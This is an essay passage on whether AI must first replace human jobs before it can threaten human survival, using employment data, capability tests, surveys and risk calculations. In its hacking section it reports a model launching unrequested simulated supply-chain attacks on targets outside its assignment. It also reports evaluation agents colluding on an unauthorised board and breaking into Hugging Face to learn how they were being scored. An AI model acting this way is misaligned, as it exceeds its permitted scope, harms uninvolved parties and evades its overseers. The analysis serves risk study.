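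These objections weaken the claim that AI caused graduates' difficulties in general more than they weaken the narrower finding about exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young workers in more and less exposed occupations, so a downturn that hit everyone equally wouldn't produce the gap they found. The gap also remains when they control for remote work. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had roughly regained their pre-pandemic relative position, but they then fell well below it.

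But the gap shrinks when the economists control for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. They describe their results as patterns, not proof that AI caused the gap. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

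Freelancers may feel the effects sooner, because a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports an analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, in which postings fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, but the whole market shrank by 19.1%, so only part of that fall is specific to beginners. Upwork's management has said AI is reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less.

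More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost less than $500, and AI still fails most of them. Clients who now write their own product descriptions with ChatGPT may accept worse work than a freelancer's because it is nearly free. AI can therefore take work from people before it matches them, the reverse of what happened with radiologists and telephone operators. Some demand has also moved to other projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, though both companies benefit from that conclusion.

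Most American firms don't yet report using AI. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 3.7% reported using it in September 2023, according to Employ America. More recently, the share rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. The 18% and 22% figures come from the same question, but the 2023 figure may not be comparable with them.

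Businesses can also use AI without replacing anyone. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had taken part in its programme for small businesses, and 86% said they used AI. Among those users, 84% reported no effect on how many people they employed, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added staff, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18% of the users had fully built AI into their main operations. These owners aren't typical, because they had chosen to join a business training programme, but even among these keen adopters, nearly as many had added staff as had cut them.

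The current generation of AI does not appear to have eliminated any occupation. Translation is one of the most obvious candidates, but postings for translation work on Upwork fell by only a fifth in a year.

### Hacking and persuasion

"Critical" is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 edition, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level. It had first applied the level below, "High", to a model seven months earlier, and only as a precaution.

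OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also claims a perfect score on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. OpenAI is judging its own product, and a reputation for power may help sell it. But the designation also had a drawback for OpenAI, which limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced requests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is outside OpenAI, tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software the victim gets from someone else. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its targets were outside the assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

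An AI model that attacks uninvolved companies in more than a quarter of its security assignments is dangerous, and the same behaviour makes it harder to employ. A human consultant who did this wouldn't keep the job. So an AI is sometimes unsuitable for work because it is strong and nobody can rely on it to stay within its instructions. This counts against the sceptic's argument about difficulty, which treats unsuitability for work as a sign of weakness.

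Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their cyber skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents don't seem to have been after power or money. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation was scoring them. Even an AI with such a limited aim can do a great deal to achieve it, and Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking depends on this possibility. The agents' coordination is also a small real example of what Karnofsky describes in his argument about AI copies, though there were only 700 agents and he considers several hundred million copies.

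Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI was then able to contain the agents, however, and the attack became a widely studied warning of the kind that Hanson expects people to get.

AI is also becoming very persuasive. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

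The donations make this more convincing than a study that only asks people whether they have changed their minds. But giving to a good cause is a small decision that people have no particular reason to resist. A general ordered to hand over control of an arsenal would be very suspicious, and would have colleagues to consult and procedures to follow. Even so, persuasion is one of the abilities on Carlsmith's list, and AI has surpassed professionals at a central part of it while canvassers still have jobs.

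### Research on AI itself

Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" was 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February, which seems to suggest that AI already does a substantial share of AI research. The company used its own models to make these ratings. They could still be accurate, but the Center for AI Safety's experience with its AI judge is a good reason to want human ratings as well.

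Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a harder test of research ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

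Two papers are a very small sample, and a researcher may judge a rival attempt at the same question harshly. Still, the results fit what happened at Epoch, where GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment and then mistook its own error for a discovery. In both cases, AI could do the technical work but fell short on the judgement needed to make that work worthwhile.

Anthropic's figure is consistent with these failures. A company chooses which work to hand over, and presumably starts with what AI does well. If a quarter of the work is well-specified engineering, AI could lead all of it without being able to choose a good research question. Such engineering can be very extensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and built a working prototype of an operating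 system from an empty folder.

The route to a takeover through AI research depends on whether engineering alone speeds up progress. An AI with poor judgement could help a great deal if researchers have more good ideas than they have time to test, but if good ideas are scarce, it will mostly produce more experiments that somebody has to check. Neither Anthropic's percentage nor two rejected papers can settle which is the case.

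### Reading the evidence together

Comparing cyber tests with employment figures is a little unfair to the sceptic, because a test can reveal an ability as soon as a model exists, while employers may take years to use it. It is fairer to compare what a single model can do in both areas. At the start of September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber danger. In October, Epoch's researchers reported that the same model couldn't do their organisation's ordinary work to an acceptable standard. So at least one dangerous ability arrived before AI could do many desk jobs, not just before employers adopted it for them.

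This counts against the loose version of the sceptic's argument, that an AI unable to do an accountant's job is too weak to be dangerous at all. It doesn't refute the necessity claim, which concerns existential catastrophe. A break-in at one company, simulated attacks and charitable donations all fall far short of that. To refute the claim, a critic would also have to show that these abilities, or slightly better ones, are enough to end humanity's control of its future, and no event in 2026 shows that.

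A defender of the claim can even cite 2026 as support. AI became very good at hacking, yet the worst known result was an attack that people noticed, traced and stopped. The agents had numbers, speed and technical skill, but apparently no plan beyond the test they were taking. On this reading, they lacked long-range planning and judgement, which is also why AI can't yet do most professional jobs, and an AI that had both could do those jobs too.

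A plausible explanation for this pattern is that the results of hacking, like those of programming, are easy to check, which makes it easy to train AI to do it. If a takeover depends mainly on abilities that are hard to check, those abilities may improve only as fast as AI's performance at ordinary professional work. The sceptic would then be roughly right that AI must first be able to replace whole professions, if only desk jobs are counted.

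The persuasion study is the best evidence against this explanation. Persuading a stranger requires tact and a sense of what they care about, which people don't usually think of as technical skills, yet AI already does it better than professionals. Someone defending the explanation can answer that a donation is also an easily measured result, and that one conversation is much simpler than a campaign lasting years. Testing AI on long projects against people who are trying to stop it would be more informative than another hacking benchmark.

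Defenders can also point to how evenly AI has improved. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 work tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually and across the board, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few areas. If dangerous abilities improve the same way, people should see large changes at work before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. But the study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and it didn't compare them with hacking, where OpenAI went from its first "High" model to its first "Critical" one in seven months.

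Defenders should rely on these tests more than on employment figures. A small effect on employment doesn't prove that a model is weak, and developers sometimes deliberately keep a capability from most users. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.2, so the number of jobs lost to it would be almost useless as a measure of its power. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence of a limit, because the models failed five out of six projects even though the testers gave them time, money and professional software.

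That limit may not last long. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best agent's odds of completing a project rose about sevenfold, from roughly 1:39 to 1:5. If the odds rose sevenfold again over the next nine months, AI would complete about 58% of the projects, and another such rise in the nine months after that would bring it to about 91%. Two scores from different test conditions are a poor basis for a forecast, and the last few projects may be much harder than the rest. But if progress were nearly that fast, AI would be dangerous yet unable to do freelance desk work for only a short time, and the sceptic's threshold would be only slightly wrong.

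Events through 2026 have not refuted the weakest version of the necessity claim, that AI must be able to do the work of at least one occupation before it can threaten human survival. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws without help can do most of the daily work of some security researchers, so AI may already have met that threshold or come close to it.

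## How AI risk work weighs job loss against catastrophe

People who work on AI risk usually treat job loss as a real but lesser problem. *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, an AI safety FAQ page, calls it "not the kind of life-and-death risk for humanity that we focus on". Someone can agree with that whether or not they think AI must replace whole professions before it can threaten human survival, but the answer affects what they should watch for. If AI must do so, job losses are at least a useful warning. If not, a government that waits for them may act too late.

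### Where job loss appears

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence warning published in May 2023, doesn't mention work. Its organisers wanted to make it easier to speak up about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said at the time that societies could manage several risks at once. He listed bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as other urgent risks, but did not list unemployment. The question of whether people should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, had appeared two months earlier in an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

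A single sentence has little room for anything else, so the omission of job loss may be weak evidence of what the signatories believed. David Krueger, who proposed the one-sentence format, had already written about economic displacement in *ARCHES*. In September 2026, he told the Los Angeles Times for *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that people hand more and more power to AI as it automates the economy.

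Some longer documents on AI risk discuss job loss. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sort the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. They treat mass unemployment as one result of the AI race rather than as a separate category of catastrophe. In that race, competition pushes companies to automate labour and neglect safety, and people come to depend on AI systems, a process that could end in catastrophe.

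The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, places labour market effects among systemic risks and loss of control among malfunctions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives jobs more prominence in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The five dangers he discusses are economic disruption, AI that pursues its own goals, the use of AI for mass destruction, the use of AI to seize power, and indirect effects that are hard to foresee.

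OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no threshold for job losses in the safety frameworks they published between April 2025 and February 2026. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI most closely tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Unemployment probably wouldn't meet the last criterion, since it usually builds up over months or years and governments can act to reduce it.

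All three companies set thresholds for AI that can accelerate or automate AI research. They are concerned about what such an AI might help build, and would presumably be just as concerned if every researcher kept their job. These thresholds are close to the weakest version of the sceptic's claim, that AI must be able to do the work of one particular occupation before it can threaten human survival.

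### Severity, reversibility and neglect

The usual case for giving catastrophe more weight than job loss starts with severity, because even mass unemployment that could ruin millions of lives would be less severe than human extinction. The difference is less clear for smaller catastrophes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put a 10% chance on AI causing catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards. In that estimate, "catastrophic" meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. American workers earn more than $10 trillion a year, so a 1% fall in their pay would cost them over $100 billion in a single year.

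People can also recover from unemployment. A government that responds badly to one wave of layoffs can raise benefits, pay for retraining or restrict automation before the next. Extinction would leave nobody to correct mistakes, so safeguards against it have to work the first time.

This argument depends on people keeping the power to change course, and writers on gradual disempowerment dispute that they will. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* considers what would follow if the ultimate danger were losing power rather than income. Governments might then need to keep people in particular jobs, perhaps in politics or infrastructure, because humanity as a whole needs the power that comes with them. Someone worried only about the welfare of individual workers has little reason to protect an official's job before a cashier's.

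The remaining argument is that extinction risk is neglected. Labour ministries, trade unions and many economists already work on unemployment, so one more person may achieve more by working on extinction. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, supports this argument by reporting that attention went mainly to AI's economic promise and risks for most of the two years before September 2026. But that month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Newspapers then covered extinction widely, though few researchers may be working on it.

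### An illustrative calculation

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI causes ten years of severe unemployment, which lowers the wellbeing of the world's eight billion people by an average of 10%. The expected loss is 0.5 × 8 billion × 10 × 0.1, or four billion years of healthy life.

Suppose AI causes extinction, and each person alive loses 40 years. The second column of the table counts only those people. The third assumes that humanity would otherwise have lasted another 1,000 years with the same population. All these numbers are invented.

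| Chance of extinction | Expected loss, people alive now | Expected loss, next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03 billion years | 0.8 billion years |
| 1% | 3.2 billion years | 80 billion years |
| 10% | 32 billion years | 800 billion years |

Whether extinction or unemployment is the greater expected loss depends on how likely extinction is, and heavily on how much weight future people get. If only people alive now count, the two expected losses are equal when the chance of extinction is 1.25%. If the chance is 0.01%, unemployment is worse even when the next 1,000 years count, but extinction would be worse if a longer future counted.

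The comparison also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that predictions of extinction aren't falsifiable, as scientific claims have to be. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%, some respondents thought it was low, and others said nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

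Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% doesn't know which row of the table applies, and has some reason to spend money on finding out.

Others object that the harms of unemployment are nearer and more certain. The calculation already accounts for how likely each harm is, but not for how sure we are about what would help. Economists have studied unemployment insurance for decades, while nobody has comparable evidence about how much a given piece of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. If the research doesn't lower that risk at all, the size of the risk is no reason to fund it.

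Adding all gains and losses into one total also raises a moral objection. A translator who loses her income so that others can have cheaper translations has a claim against the people who gained. A slightly lower risk of extinction doesn't settle that claim, even though she benefits from it too. This is a good argument for compensating her, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing extinction.

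Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, doubts that people should choose between worrying about unemployment and worrying about extinction. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction*, she compares the choice to asking whether someone wears a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. If AI agents with the wrong goals can do everything better than people, she expects them to outcompete people as workers, investors, political strategists and persuaders. Unemployment would then be the most visible part of a general loss of power.

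Grace accepts that mass unemployment and extinction could each happen without the other. AI that cared about people in the right way might leave everyone unemployed but safe, and an extremely competent AI might kill everyone before it had taken any jobs. The second case is a counterexample only to the claim that AI must actually replace workers before it can threaten human survival. It doesn't show that AI could threaten survival without being able to replace them, because her argument starts from AI that is already better than people at everything. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of her post, *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, thinks AI that simply obeyed its developer would be enough to prevent extinction, and would then worry mainly about a few companies controlling it.

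### How much risk growth is worth

Automation also makes people richer, and a society might accept some risk for that. The economist Charles Jones works out how much in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, a society uses AI for T years and then stops. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and carries a risk δ of extinction. The society chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

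The first factor is the probability of surviving, and the second is how good life is at the level of consumption reached. The best time to stop is when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Jones compares the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, with the growth in consumption from AI divided by the risk of extinction. If AI adds 10% to consumption each year and brings a 1% risk of extinction, that ratio is 10, so another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six, which rises as people get richer because they have more to lose.

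How quickly it rises depends on γ, which describes how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as a person consumes more. When γ is higher, a second car or a tenth holiday adds less to a person's life.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2.4% |

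In Jones's model, a society with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while one with γ = 2 would stop using AI after less than five years. Economists disagree about the right value of γ. Jones also finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years don't lose their appeal the way extra consumption does.

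Everyone in this model shares the growth equally, so automation leaves nobody worse off. For a worker whose income never rises, g is zero, and under the same formula no risk is worth accepting. A shareholder and a laid-off clerk could therefore agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether to go ahead with AI.

### Two dates for full automation

AI Impacts' surveys are the best-known source on both the timing of automation and the probability of extinction. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest edition, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results.

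| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 | 2098 |
| Gap | 69 years | 56 years |
| Median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 10% |

A sceptic who thinks AI must fully automate labour before it can threaten human survival could take the researchers' estimate of 2098 to mean about 70 safe years. If the threshold is instead high-level machine intelligence, the same researchers' answers imply only 16 such years. The two definitions describe nearly the same event, so most of the difference may come from how the questions were worded.

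Other answers from the 2023 survey also make the later date hard to believe. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median answer was 60%. If high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2047, that suggests a better-than-even chance by 2077, nearly four decades before the date for full automation. The discrepancy is large, even though medians from different questions don't combine exactly and being vastly better isn't quite the same as being cheaper.

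One possible explanation is that the word "all" encourages people to look for an exception. The blog post *AI Impacts Survey* suggests that some respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job, or expected someone to keep working. If they did think this way despite the instructions, their dates reflect when AI would take over the last protected job, which helps little in judging what AI could do to humanity.

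The forecasts also depended on how AI Impacts asked for dates. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied that high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the data and recommends giving a range, with full automation most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

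Even specialists mix up the thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the gap as an effect of wording, but it describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker. A sceptic who used this definition could claim safety only until a considerably earlier date.

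Holden Karnofsky doubts that unemployment will come well before the more extreme dangers. In the Cold Takes post *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI*, he finds it odd to expect AI to outcompete low-skilled workers decades before it outcompetes highly skilled ones. He worries that people expect this because they assume the same things will be hard for AI as for humans.

### What the extinction figures mean

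The 10% in the newest survey covers extinction and similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean answer to that question was 18.3%. Across the three versions of AI Impacts' question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean was 16.2% in 2023.

Small changes in wording affect these numbers too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that four different questions in 2023 got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The question with the 10% median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That can't be more likely than the same outcome from AI for any reason, yet the question about the specific cause got the higher median. Different respondents answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent,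 but a difference of a few percentage points shouldn't carry much weight.

AI Impacts emailed invitations for the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the conferences AI Impacts recruited from. Expertise in machine learning may not help much in judging existential risk, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

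None of this tests the necessity claim, because AI Impacts didn't ask whether extinction could come before full automation. Someone who expected every job to be automatable by 2098 and put a 10% chance on extinction after that would be consistent with the survey results. One version of the 2023 question asked about extinction within 100 years, but that period ends in 2123, seven years after the median date for full automation. To learn what researchers think of the claim, someone would have to ask them how likely extinction is while people can still do some jobs better than machines.

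Researchers can also think a risk is likely enough to matter without it being their main worry. In the 2024 survey, 83% said that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, as did around 70% for growing inequality, but only 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main worry in free-text answers.

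### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of the 2023 statement said it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to focus on known risks rather than speculative ones. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing warnings about AI's agency from people who had invested billions in the companies building it. On this view, politicians who focus on extinction have less time for workers whom automated systems have unfairly rejected, and the companies responsible escape scrutiny.

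Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about its immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various risks worried them.

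Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, including biased decisions and job losses. Every group worried much more about these immediate harms than about existential ones. This is strong evidence that people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about jobs.

The headline experiment is weaker evidence about governments and newspapers, which have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and the experiment can't show which ones it would drop. To find out, researchers would have to track what committees, funders and editors did before and after extinction became news. September 2026 would be a good starting point.

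### What the public fears

In 2025 polls, most Americans took both dangers seriously. In August, 71% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Two months later, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same YouGov poll, 63% thought people were likely to lose control of AI, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

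The 71% and 53% figures don't show that people fear unemployment more, because one poll asked what concerned people and the other asked what they thought was likely. Someone may think extinction fairly likely but rarely worry about it. Hoes and Gilardi's comparison is more reliable because the same people rated both kinds of risk on the same scale, and they were clearly more worried about the immediate ones.

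Audiences at public events on AI risk can have very different views from the wider public, presumably because people who choose to attend are more worried than most. At one Harvard event, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken.

By September 2026 much of the polling was about what governments should do. NDTV reported a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development, and 65% wanted American companies to pace themselves even if China wouldn't agree to. People could have given these answers because they worried about jobs or because they worried about extinction.
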